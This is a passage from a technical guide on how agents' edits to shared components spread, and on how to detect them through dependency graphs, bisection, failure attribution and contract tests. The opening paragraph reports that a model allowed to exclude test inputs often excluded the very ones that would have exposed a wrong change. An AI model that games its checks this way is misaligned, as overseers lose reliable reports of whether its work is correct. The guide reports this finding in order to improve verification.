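A model can also write the edge inputs. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to three per task after reading the release note but not the program, and in the first experiment this reduced the share of wrong repairs accepted to 7.0%. The researchers got the expected results by running the old program on the old version, so the model didn't have to predict them. When they let the model mark inputs for which the old result no longer applied, and removed those from the check, that share rose to 15.7% because the model often marked inputs that would have exposed the change.

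The models did worse when they had to supply the expected results themselves. Of the 23 wrong programs from GPT-5.6 Luna, 15 passed the typical inputs and the model's own tests, and the edge input caught only 4 of those 15. The models' tests also rejected correct programs, including 13% of those from GPT-5.6 Luna and 65% of those from gpt-oss-20b, because the models had gotten the expected results wrong.

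## How can you find out which agents an edit will reach?

You can test an edit against the agents that depend on it only if you know which agents those are. In the furniture shop, the billing agent would have found the refund agent by searching for calls to list_orders, but it would have missed the forecasting agent, which only reads the refund report. A dependency graph should show both agents.

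### Building a dependency graph

A dependency graph consists of nodes and links. A node is anything that an agent can edit or read, such as a function, a prompt, a tool or a report. A link runs from one node to another if changing the first could change the second. Four nodes are enough for the shop:

```text
list_orders --> invoices
list_orders --> refund report --> forecast
```

You can find the two links from list_orders by searching the code. The link to the forecast has to come from another source, such as a record that the forecasting agent opened the refund report. You can then find everything an edit could reach by starting at the edited node and following the links from each node you reach until no new ones appear.

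In a larger system, the links come from several sources. A call graph shows which functions call which others, and a package manifest file lists the outside software a program installs.

| Source | Links it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Imports and call graphs | Code that loads or calls other code | Calls that the program chooses while running, and data that passes through files |
| Package manifests | Outside packages and their versions | Prompts, memory and online services |
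| Prompt and skill loading records | Instructions that entered an agent's input | Whether the agent followed them |
| Tool-call logs | Tools that an agent called, with inputs and results | Which earlier result each call relied on |
| Records of which agent read which output | Links through reports, files and databases | Reads outside the recorded system, and reads that have not happened yet |

### What the sources miss

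Programmers usually obtain imports and call graphs by static analysis, which examines code without running it. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough for programs built from agents. In its example, a research agent can search the web and an operations agent can send email. The research agent's settings include a "handoff" to the operations agent. The framework (the library that runs the agents) acts on that setting while the program runs, and no function in the program calls the operations agent. The two agents also share a stored session, so what one writes there may influence the other.

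AgentFlow reads such settings for five frameworks. Its graph shows each agent's components, where control can pass and where information can flow. Since nobody can predict from the code whether the research agent will hand over a task, the graph includes every link the program permits. Wang and colleagues applied the tool to 5,399 agent programs but used the graphs to list components and find security risks, not to predict the effects of edits.

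Package manifests leave out much of what shapes an agent's behavior. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that system prompts and the initial contents of an agent's memory are not part of any software package. An MCP server comes as a package, but *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) notes that its tool names, descriptions and input schemas also affect what agents plan to do. Both works propose a fuller inventory that includes these items.

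An inventory shows which skills an agent could have used, but a team needs loading records to find out which ones it loaded in a particular run. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that these records have limits. In a published demonstration of Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, the record shows that Claude read two instruction files, but not that it followed them. The researchers also compared eight systems against a list of responsibilities for managing skills. Of the 15 items they rated as only partly in place or not established, 14 concerned recording how agents used skills and learning from those records.

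Tool-call logs list events in order and leave the dependencies between them implicit, as *AgentTrails* (2026) observes. One tool may also save something in a file, database or cache that another tool retrieves much later, a kind of indirect link that *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, therefore suggests labeling every link by how it is known:

- An observed link comes from the log itself, for example when two steps use the same named file.
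- A declared link comes from extra logging that somebody added to record what each step reads and writes.
- An inferred link rests on an assumption, such as that each step relied on every earlier one.

Even an observed link shows only that two steps accessed the same thing. In one collection of runs, the logs did not show which database reads an agent had used when it changed a record, so Zhao linked each change to all earlier reads.

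Zhao also tested whether such links help predict which runs will fail. In three of six collections, predictions using the links were better than those of a simple model based on run length and similar counts. But when Zhao rewired the links at random, keeping the number of links for each step the same, the predictions were about as good. The test was narrow and did not concern edits, but it is a reason not to trust a graph just because it looks detailed.

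The most direct remedy is to record what each agent read. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) stores every agent decision with the data it used and the output it produced, so a query can trace a faulty output to the later results that relied on it. In the shop, this query would lead from the refund report to the forecast. It would miss an agent that reads the report only in December if the records end in June.

Static analysis tends to include links that never matter, while logs omit links that haven't been used yet. If you combine them, you miss fewer dependents but get more false alarms.

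Some teams also maintain a graph by hand. The software-testing company mabl describes a registry of more than 850 lines that covers 79 code repositories. It lists which repositories rely on which others, who owns each database table, which message channels connect the services and in what order to merge changes. Agents consult it before working on a feature that spans several repositories. The company has more than 100 repositories, so the registry may not include all of them, and the company does not report how many dependencies it misses. The company reports fewer failures since it gave agents the registry and other shared context, but it does not measure the registry's effect separately.

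### Undeclared consumers

Engineers encountered missing links of this kind before language-model agents existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which drew on experience with predictive models at Google, used the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that silently uses a model's output as input. For example, one team might write a model's predictions to a log file, and another team might start to rely on that file. A later change to the model, even an improvement, could then harm a system that the first team had never heard of.

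One of their examples resembles the edit to list_orders. A model learns from an input that is consistently wrong, perhaps always too high, and compensates for the error. Somebody then corrects the input without telling anyone, and the model's predictions get worse because it still compensates.

The same paper also describes a principle about the parts of a single machine-learning system, called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Because a model combines its inputs, changing one can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. The principle is more helpful when applied to the inputs that one model receives together than to a whole company, where it would link every node in a dependency graph to every other and make the graph useless. An agent's inputs include its system prompt and the descriptions of all its tools and skills, so the graph should link each of these to the agent,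 even a skill that the agent never opens.

Compilers could already trace dependencies in code, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were much rarer. They recommended restricting access to outputs, so that nobody can start using one unnoticed, and labeling data sources so that automatic checks can trace their users. If the forecasting agent had needed permission to read the refund report, the shop would have had a record of that link. Sculley and colleagues drew on experience and did not count how often undeclared consumers caused failures. Agents could make undeclared consumers more common, since an agent that searches a shared folder for useful data can become one during a single task.

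### Propagation cost

Once the graph exists, a team may want to know how exposed the whole system is to edits. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, approached this question with a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each element of a program. A cell contains a 1 if a change to the element in that row could affect the element in that column. The propagation cost is the share of cells that contain a 1 after indirect links are included:

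*P* = (number of cells with a direct or indirect link) / *n*²,

where *n* is the number of elements. Each element counts as reaching itself. For the shop, the matrix is:

| Edited node | list_orders | Invoices | Refund report | Forecast | Nodes reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| list_orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (indirect) | 4 |
| Invoices | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refund report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

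Each of the four nodes reaches itself, which fills 4 of the 16 cells, and the three direct links fill 3 more. The indirect link from list_orders to the forecast brings the total to 8, so the propagation cost is 8/16, or 50%. An edit to a randomly chosen node could therefore reach half of the nodes on average, including the edited one. Leaving out the cells in which a node reaches itself would lower the figure to 4/12, or 33%, but this choice matters much less in a system with thousands of nodes.

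Nodes vary widely around the average. An edit to list_orders could reach everything, but an edit to the code that writes the invoices could reach only the invoices. The billing agent could therefore have removed the cancelled orders safely in its own code.

MacCormack and his coauthors compared two large programs written by people, the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser. Linux was an open-source project, while a company had developed the first version of Mozilla as proprietary software. They found that Linux was more modular than that first version, meaning that its parts depended less on one another. A deliberate redesign then made Mozilla more modular than Linux.

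Comparing two programs cannot show whether open-source development itself leads to more modular software, especially since an operating system and a browser do different jobs. Mozilla's redesign is more useful evidence for teams with shared components, because comparing the browser before and after shows that developers can reduce how far changes could spread.

### How likely is a change to spread?

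Propagation cost treats every possible effect alike. A more realistic estimate gives each link a probability. Suppose that an edit to list_orders has a 0.5 chance of changing the refund report, and that a changed report has a 0.4 chance of changing the forecast. The chance that the edit changes the forecast by this route is

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The 0.4 must be the chance that the forecast changes given that the edit has changed the report. The forecast also changes for unrelated reasons, so how often it changes overall would be the wrong number.

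If the forecasting agent also read the invoices, the edit would have a second route to it and a higher chance of reaching it. If that route also had a 0.2 chance and the two routes were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The true chance is lower because the routes tend to fail together. In a month without cancellations, the edit changes neither the invoices nor the refund report.

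Nobody is likely to know the probability for every link in a large system. A branching model, of the kind used for epidemics, needs only one number, *R*, the average number of newly affected dependents for each affected one. The first affected dependent leads to *R* more on average, those lead to *R*², and so on. When *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

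The expected total is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If every component has three dependents and each link has a 0.3 chance of passing on a change, *R* is 0.9. Halving that chance to 0.15 lowers *R* to 0.45 and the expected total from 10 to about 1.8. When *R* is 1 or more, the sum grows without bound, and only the size of the real system limits the expected spread.

When *R* is close to 1, a small error in *R* changes the total a lot. Estimates of 0.85 and 0.95 for the same system give totals of about 7 and 20. The model is therefore better for understanding why weaker links help so much than for predicting how many agents a particular edit will affect.

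The formula also assumes that *R* is the same at every step, that affected components have no dependents in common, that each dependent changes only once and that the links stay the same. In real systems, the first assumption fails when a change reaches a function with hundreds of users. The second fails whenever two affected agents contribute to the same report, and the formula then counts that report twice.

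Agents that edit in response can break the other two assumptions. An affected agent may repair its own code, which stops the change from spreading. But if the refund agent puts the cancelled orders back into list_orders, the invoices are wrong again. The billing agent then removes the orders a second time, and the two can keep undoing each other's work. The model would count each agent only once. The refund agent might instead start reading the order database directly, which removes one link from the graph and adds another.

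Such loops can arise even between systems with no link in the code. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system selects products and another selects reviews. An improvement to either changes what visitors click, and the other system adjusts to the new clicks. A graph built from code and logs would not show either system depending on the other.

### The accuracy of change-impact analysis

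Change-impact analysis tries to identify the parts of a program that an edit will affect. Precision and recall measure its accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged parts that the edit affects, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of affected parts that the tool flags, so low recall means many missed dependents.

Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, tested this on 263 commits that people had made to 22 Java projects. The researchers separated the changes that fixed a reported bug from those that the fix had made necessary elsewhere. Each method received the bug report and the fix, except for static analysis, which used only the fix, and had to identify the other changes:

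| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| Static analysis, then one prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Static analysis, then three agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.9% | 33.8% |

About two-thirds of the items flagged by the best version of the tool were false alarms, and it missed about two-thirds of the affected items. If an edit affected six functions, a tool with this accuracy would flag about six, but only two of those would be correct. Analyzing a commit took a median of about 11 seconds and cost a median of about 0.6 US cents.

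Some of the errors come from the tool's design. Its static analysis followed only direct links and ignored both outside libraries and connections that form while a program runs. The models could not open the rest of the project's code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, so a current agent that can search the project would probably do better.

The correct answers were uncertain too. When three researchers labeled the same 100 commits, any two researchers' lists of affected items overlapped by only 51% on average. The answers also included only code that the developers had changed, so an affected function that a tool found but the developers had overlooked would count as a false alarm. The researchers left out commits in which the fix required no other changes, so the results don't show how often the tool would raise an alarm about a harmless edit.

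Repeating the analysis can give a different answer. The researchers ran the single-prompt version three times on each commit. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the same list all three times for 262 of the 263 commits, but GPT-5.4 Mini did so for only 57. An agent that relied on GPT-5.4 Mini might warn a dependent on one run but not on the next.

Finding the files an edit affects is easier than finding the functions, but still difficult. In one task from *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), a search method is given an edit and must find the other files it affects. The score for each of the 58 examples is 1 divided by the position of the first correct file in the results. The best method averaged 0.29, about what it would score if the first correct file always came third or fourth. An agent could work through such a list, but the score does not measure whether the list includes the other affected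 files.

A more practical test uses edits that agents left unfinished. *GraphScent* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent had failed to change at least one file that the developers' solution changed. A check based on the dependency graph listed a missed file in 11 of 22 tasks when the agent used Gemma 4 31B, and in 21 of 71 when it used a smaller model. The paper then tested whether a language model could tell the missed files from neighboring files that needed no change. Given one of each, the model would rank the missed file higher about 58% to 66% of the time, depending on which model was used, compared with 50% for guessing. The language models could therefore do little to filter out the graph check's false alarms.

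A correctly flagged dependent may still work after the edit. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) studied code that language models had reorganized and often found signs that the changes could affect callers elsewhere in the project. It treats these signs as reasons to check further, not as evidence that the callers would fail.

One way to check is to run the relevant tests. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a coding agent a text file that listed the tests related to each source file. The agent looked up the files it had edited, ran their tests and repaired any failures before submitting its work. Their tool built the list from imports, calls, inheritance and test file names. On 100 tasks with the small model Qwen3-Coder 30B, the agent broke 6.08% of previously passing tests with ordinary instructions and 1.82% with the list. Instructions to write tests first,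 without the list, raised the share to 9.94%.

Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests, arop from 562 to 155. In one task, the agent broke 322 tests without the list and 12 with it. In the other, it broke 80 without the list and submitted no edit with it. The share of submitted edits that broke at least one test did not fall (30.2% without the list and 33.3% with it), so the list may prevent a few very damaging edits without making regressions less common. In a second experiment with 25 tasks and another model, the agent broke no tests with or without the list. Both experiments involved one agent checking its own edits, and the list could include only dependents that already had tests.

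## How do you find the edit that caused a change in behavior?

A dependency graph shows which agents an edit could affect. When an agent starts doing worse for no known reason, you have to trace the links backward, from the agent to the edit. Suppose the furniture shop's forecasting agent sets the refund reserve too low. Its own files haven't changed, and the edit to list_orders is two links away. Other agents may have edited a prompt, a skill and a tool in the same week. The effects of overlapping edits can be hard to tell apart, as in the Claude Code case, where three changes together looked like one general decline.

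There may also be no harmful edit to find. An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next with nothing changed, and sometimes the test itself is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent. It describes differential testing, which means running the same candidate (the thing under test) with one controlled change to the agent, the surrounding program or the environment, and checking whether the candidate still fails. If the failure disappears, the cause may lie in what was changed.

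### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs. If you run two identical versions 100 times each, chance alone will produce a gap of five or more successes in about four in ten comparisons. A real drop to 75% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies a standard formula to this problem. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates before and after the edit, the number of runs needed for each version is

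*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

At 5% significance, identical versions appear different in 5% of comparisons, which sets *z*₁ at 1.96. At 80% power, the test detects a real fall of the given size 80% of the time, which sets *z*₂ at 0.84. The first factor is then about 7.85.

- For a fall from 80% to 75%, *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 runs per version.
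- For a fall from 80% to 77%, *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,940 runs per version.

Bhardwaj's own version tests only for a fall, not for a change in either direction, which lowers the first figure to about 860.

Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce these numbers. With separate samples, one version may get more of the easy tasks by luck. With the same tasks, shared successes and failures cancel, as Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, point out for any two methods tested on the same cases. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the old version solves and *c* the share that only the new one solves. The fall is *d* = *b* − *c*, and the number of tasks needed is roughly

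*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c* − *d*²) / *d*².

If an edit breaks 7.5% of the tasks (*b*) and fixes 2.5% (*c*), the success rate again falls by 5 points, but running about 310 tasks once on each version is enough. The number is this low only because the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task independently had an 80% chance of success before the edit and 75% after it, *b* would be 20% and *c* 15%, and the formula would again give 1,090 tasks.

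### Bisection through 64 edits

Bisection searches a history of edits by repeatedly halving it, and Git has a built-in command for this. Suppose the agent worked well before a series of 64 edits and works badly after them. You test the version after edit 32. If the agent works badly there, the responsible edit is among the first 32. Otherwise, it is among the last 32. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough to find the edit if only one is responsible and every test is reliable.

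A single wrong comparison discards the half that contains the responsible edit, and later comparisons search only the other half. If each comparison is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Repeating each comparison three times and taking the majority result raises this to 84%, but it triples the number of runs, which is already more than 6,500 for six comparisons at 1,090 runs per version.

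Some tools avoid these runs by having a model read the code. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), an agent bisects a file's history, checking at each step whether a known bug is present. It starts from the commit that fixed the bug, which isn't available when an agent's success rate has just dropped for unknown reasons. *LLMBisect* (2025) also uses a model to find the commit that introduced a bug, and takes a majority vote because the model's answers vary. Voting helps only when the errors differ from run to run. In one case, when the researchers withheld either the commit messages or the code changes, the model chose the same wrong commit all seven times.

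Bisection may also find only one of the edits that together cause a problem. Suppose edit 20 added the price cache described earlier and edit 50 added the bulk update. Every version from edit 50 onward can return an old price, so bisection leads to edit 50. Reverting it would stop the wrong prices, but the cache would cause the same problem as soon as another agent wrote directly to the database. Bisection also relies on the history changing from good to bad only once. If edit 55 hid the fault and edit 60 exposed it again, the search could end at either 50 or 60.

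*VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the programs that surround agents, includes an experiment that suggests combined faults are especially damaging. The researchers inserted faults into 297 successful runs and replayed them. One fault made 35.7% of the runs fail. Two made 81.0% fail, compared with the roughly 59% expected if the faults had acted independently. The excess may come partly from which faults the researchers paired, since some kinds almost never caused a failure and others almost always did. The experiment tested artificial faults in recorded runs, not edits that agents had made to shared components.

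### Removing edits one at a time or in pairs

Ablation starts from the current version, removes one edit and checks whether the behavior recovers. Anthropic found the harmful length limit in Claude Code's prompt this way. Removing edits in pairs as well can distinguish three situations that look identical at first. In this invented example, the success rate was 80% before edits A and B and is 70% after them:

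| Cause of the fall | Both edits present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| A and B in combination | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Either A or B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The price cache and the bulk update belong in the second row, because removing either one restores the right price. The third row would apply if two agents had each added a filter for cancelled orders. Removing either filter alone would change nothing, so someone who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that neither edit caused the change.

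Removing 64 edits one at a time takes 64 tests, but removing every possible pair takes 2,016, so it makes sense to narrow the list first. A dependency graph can set aside edits with no known route to the failing agent, and bisection can indicate where the failure began. A long list also produces false leads, because about three of 64 harmless edits tested at 5% significance will appear to matter by chance. Some edits can't be removed separately because later code calls a function they added.

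### AgentAssay's three verdicts

Both methods require a decision after every comparison, and a forced choice between "worse" and "not worse" causes many of the errors. AgentAssay, a framework for testing agents after a change, adds a third verdict. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate and compares the interval with a required minimum:

- If the whole interval is at or above the minimum, the verdict is pass.
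- If the whole interval is below it, the verdict is fail.
- If the interval includes values on both sides, the verdict is inconclusive.

Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The interval starts at about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes. In a bisection, an inconclusive verdict would be a reason to run more tests before discarding half the history.

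AgentAssay reduces the number of runs by checking after each one whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number from 100 to 22 across three kinds of task. But the agents passed every run in these experiments, which is the easiest case for early stopping. Bhardwaj calculates that an agent whose true success rate is exactly the 90% minimum would need about 52 runs on average.

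The reported saving rises to 100% when the system analyzes stored records and makes no new runs. Stored records can't be used to tell whether a new edit has made an agent worse, because the new version has no records yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges that only the old version's runs can be reused in that case, which saves about half.

AgentAssay can also compare features such as which tools an agent used and how many steps it took. This comparison detected changes 86% of the time, while the pass-or-fail comparison detected none because the success rate never changed. The experiments therefore don't show how well either method catches a harmful edit, and Bhardwaj was still preparing tests with deliberate regressions.

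### Finding the responsible agent and step

When several agents work on one task, the log of a failed run might show where to start looking. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best automatic methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

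Models have improved since. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and other recent models on Who&When logs. Two newer benchmarks are harder in different ways. TraceElephant, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 220 failures with complete records and lets an agent rerun the failed system. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,140 failures in which the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end.

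| Benchmark | Model or method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 29 steps) | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant | Agent that reruns the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Search for evidence with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The Who&When percentages are based on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes the long-log score by nearly 4 points. The newest models may do better on all three benchmarks.

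Naming the right agent is much easier than understanding the failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, named the right agent in 59.8% of the long Who&When logs but the right step in only 6.9%. On LongRCA Bench, always naming the agent role most often at fault in each type of task would score 40.3%.

Halving the log fails here for the same reason it fails with noisy comparisons. When a model repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake, it found the right step in 12.9% of TraceElephant cases, compared with 28.1% when it read the whole log at once. Hiding the input each agent had received also reduced the accuracy of the best log-reading method from about 30% to 19%.

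Some high scores come from accidental clues. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, has 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run. Xu and Gao found that a simple word-based classifier, reading each step separately, picked out 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in two of the benchmark's systems. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% in one of those systems. The classifier never compared a step with the rest of the run, so its success is little evidence of how well it would find mistakes in real logs.

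There may also be no single correct step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1%. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. On LongRCA Bench, two people who labeled the same failure chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, before experts settled the disagreements. The benchmarks also use different rules for assigning blame. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking it misses the error, the blame goes to the checker in TraceElephant and to the agent that invented the fact in LongRCA Bench.

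These benchmarks cover mistakes made within a run, but an edit to a shared component usually happens before the run starts. In the shop, someone who read the logs perfectly could trace the problem only as far as the refund agent's call to list_orders. To find the billing agent's edit, they would also need to know which version of the function ran and what had changed since the last good month.

### Deciding which agent's skill to change

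*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, from October 2026, connects a team's failures to instructions that somebody can edit. Its method, GRSE, has a team of agents answer each question four times with the same skills. Each answer receives a score *r*, which GRSE compares with the four scores' mean and standard deviation:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

If one of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the right answer gets *A* = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A language model then compares the four runs agent by agent to find what the successful one did differently.

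In one example, the second agent answered "not mentioned" in three runs out of four. This was reasonable, because the first agent's search had found nothing useful in those runs. In the fourth run, the first agent worded its search differently and found the answer. GRSE therefore wrote a new search skill for the first agent and left the second agent's instructions unchanged.

The model must cite the steps that support its diagnosis, and the program checks that those steps exist and belong to the agent identified as at fault. GRSE then tests each agent's revised skills while the other agent keeps its old ones, and accepts them if the team's score does not fall. It combines the accepted revisions without another acceptance test, so two revisions that work separately could still interfere with each other.

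To test GRSE, the researchers planted helpful, harmful and irrelevant skills. GRSE correctly rated all five helpful and harmful skills after its first update. MASkills, an earlier method that evaluates each run separately, rated three correctly but gave good ratings to two harmful skills, in at least one case apparently because the skill had been present in successful runs. GRSE also restored the team's score to 66.9, about the same as with only the helpful skills (66.7), while MASkills ended at 58.4. The researchers ran each method only once in this test.

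Comparing the answers to each question before and after the revisions showed losses that were not visible in the average score. On one set of questions, the skills from MASkills lowered the average by only 0.3 points, but this was because gains on other questions offset most of the 6.8 points lost when right answers became wrong. With GRSE, the same kind of loss was 3.1 points, and the average rose by 7.4.

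GRSE comes closest of these methods to tracing one agent's behavior to another agent's instructions. But it has been tested only on pairs of agents answering questions, and it used 1.6 to 2.9 times as many tokens during training as MASkills. It diagnoses problems by comparing runs that differed by chance, so a skill that harms all four runs equally leaves no difference to compare, although the model still reads those runs for clues. Removing the suspected skill and running the same questions again would test more directly whether it caused the failures.

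## What can contract tests catch, and what do they miss?

By the time anyone traces late refunds back to list_orders, the shop has already paid for them, so it would be cheaper to stop the edit before release. But the billing agent's own tests covered only invoices. A contract test, which states what a dependent needs from a component and runs whenever the component changes, would also have checked something the refund agent needs.

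### Consumer-driven contracts

The method is older than AI agents. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a service that searches a company's product catalogue. The service is the provider, and the two programs that use it are its consumers. Each search result has a field for whether the product is in stock. The provider gets this value from an old inventory system that is expensive to use, and neither consumer uses the value. But the provider can't remove the field, because both consumers check every result against the full published format and would reject one without it.

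In Robinson's solution, each consumer checks only what it uses. One consumer needs a catalogue number, a name and a price, so it has an assertion for each. The provider runs the assertions from all its consumers, together called the consumer-driven contract, as part of its own tests. It can now remove the stock field without failing a test, but removing the price fails one before any consumer receives the new version.

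Pact, an open-source testing tool, automates this in two stages, so the consumer and provider don't have to run together. First, the consumer's test runs against a stand-in for the provider. The test specifies the request the consumer will send and the minimal response it needs, and confirms that the consumer's code can handle that response. Pact saves these pairs of requests and responses in a file. Then it replays the requests against the real provider, which passes if each response contains at least the data in the minimal one.

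Each contract test result applies to only one pair of versions. In an example from Pact's *Can I Deploy*, version 23 of a consumer works with versions 56 and 58 of the provider but not with version 57. A consumer can add an expectation that the provider has never met. Pact can mark it as pending so that it doesn't block the provider's releases. Once the provider has met the expectation, Pact treats any later failure as an incompatible change by the provider.

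### A contract for list_orders

The refund agent needs cancelled orders to appear in the list. Its contract test adds a known cancelled order to the test data and looks for it in the result:

```python
def test_refund_agent_sees_cancelled_orders():
    add_order(id=17, month="2026-06", status="cancelled")
    result = list_orders("2026-06")
    assert any(o.id == 17 and o.status == "cancelled"
               for o in result)
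```

A schema check would look only at the form of the result, which is a list of orders before and after the edit:

| Check | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Schema: the result is a list of orders | Passes | Passes |
| Billing agent's test: no invoice for a cancelled order | Fails | Passes |
| Refund agent's contract test: order 17 is in the list | Passes | Fails |

The failure shows that the billing agent's method is wrong, although its goal is fine. If the agent moves the new condition into its own code, all three checks pass.

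The contract test catches the edit only because its example contains a cancelled order. If the refund agent's contract had required only a list of orders, each with an ID and a status, the test would still have passed after the edit. Pact's *Introduction* calls the method "contract by example", and a contract of this kind can catch only changes that affect its examples.

Pact also advises developers to test the messages that programs exchange and to leave the provider's behavior to the provider's own tests. Detailed tests of the provider's behavior tend to break whenever that behavior changes, even harmlessly. The refund agent's test comes close to ignoring this advice, because whether the list should include cancelled orders is a question about behavior. A developer who followed the advice strictly might test only the form of the response and miss the edit. To catch silent changes like this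 one, it is worth accepting somewhat brittle tests for the few behaviors that a dependent cannot work without.

### Needs that nobody wrote down

A contract test checks only the requirements that someone has written into it. The kind of reliance Hyrum's law describes is easy to overlook. For example, the refund agent has always received cancelled orders, so it had no reason to write a test for them.

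Contract tests also miss effects outside the response. In Pact's example of a request to create an order, the contract test checks that both programs agree on the request and the response, but not that the order reaches the database.

Contract tests can also miss effects on indirect dependents. The forecasting agent could have a contract test for the refund report, but the shop would normally run it when someone changes the refund agent. The edit to list_orders would not trigger the test unless the shop used a dependency graph to choose which tests to run.

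Agents can write some of the missing contracts. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had an agent read a piece of Google's code, write down what the code requires and guarantees, and then write tests. They gave the agent the corrected versions of 90 files that had once contained production bugs, without telling it about the bugs, and then ran its tests on the faulty versions. The tests caught 54.9% of the bugs when the written contract covered the behavior the bug broke, and 19.4% when it did not.

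Some of that gap may exist because bugs that are easy to describe are also easy to test for. Even when the contract included the right behavior, the tests missed nearly half of the bugs. The experiment also used a single agent, which worked mainly from the provider's side. An agent that reads only list_orders can describe what the function does, but it can't tell that the refund agent depends on the cancelled orders.

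### Contracts for agents whose output varies

An agent may word the same correct report differently each time, so a test that expects an exact text will reject good work. Contracts for agents instead set conditions that many different runs can meet. For the refund agent, these could include:

- A condition on the outcome: the report lists the deposit for order 17, in any wording.
- A condition on the steps: the agent confirms that the customer paid the deposit before it approves a refund.
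- A prohibition: the agent never refunds the same deposit twice.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) builds a method on such conditions. The method adapts design by contract, an older practice in which programmers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Song's contracts list acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the decision to a person. Because an agent can pass once by luck, each test runs several times, and the agent must obey the safety rules in every run.

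One of Song's rules would have helped the shop. It requires a contract to specify when an empty search result counts as a "no", because a search can find nothing even when something exists. The refund agent would then have had to confirm that its source included cancelled orders before reporting that no refunds were due. Song also writes separate contracts for the whole system, for each agent and for each handover between agents. Song provides worked examples but no controlled experiment, so the method's effect on failures is unknown.

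An assume-guarantee contract can help show which component is at fault. It has an assumption *A* about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about its own behavior. The agent meets the contract if, in every run, *G* holds or *A* fails. For the refund agent, *A* could be that list_orders returns every order for the month, and *G* that the agent reports every deposit owed on the cancelled ones. After the billing agent's edit, *A* is false, so the refund agent has not broken its contract and the thing to check is list_orders.

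*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this to agents' tool calls. In its example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only up to the authorized limit. The paper's system, ContrAgent, turns each contract into a small program that follows the sequence of tool calls. The program can block a call that would violate the contract, or check the record of a finished run. The checking uses no language model, so the same record always gets the same verdict.

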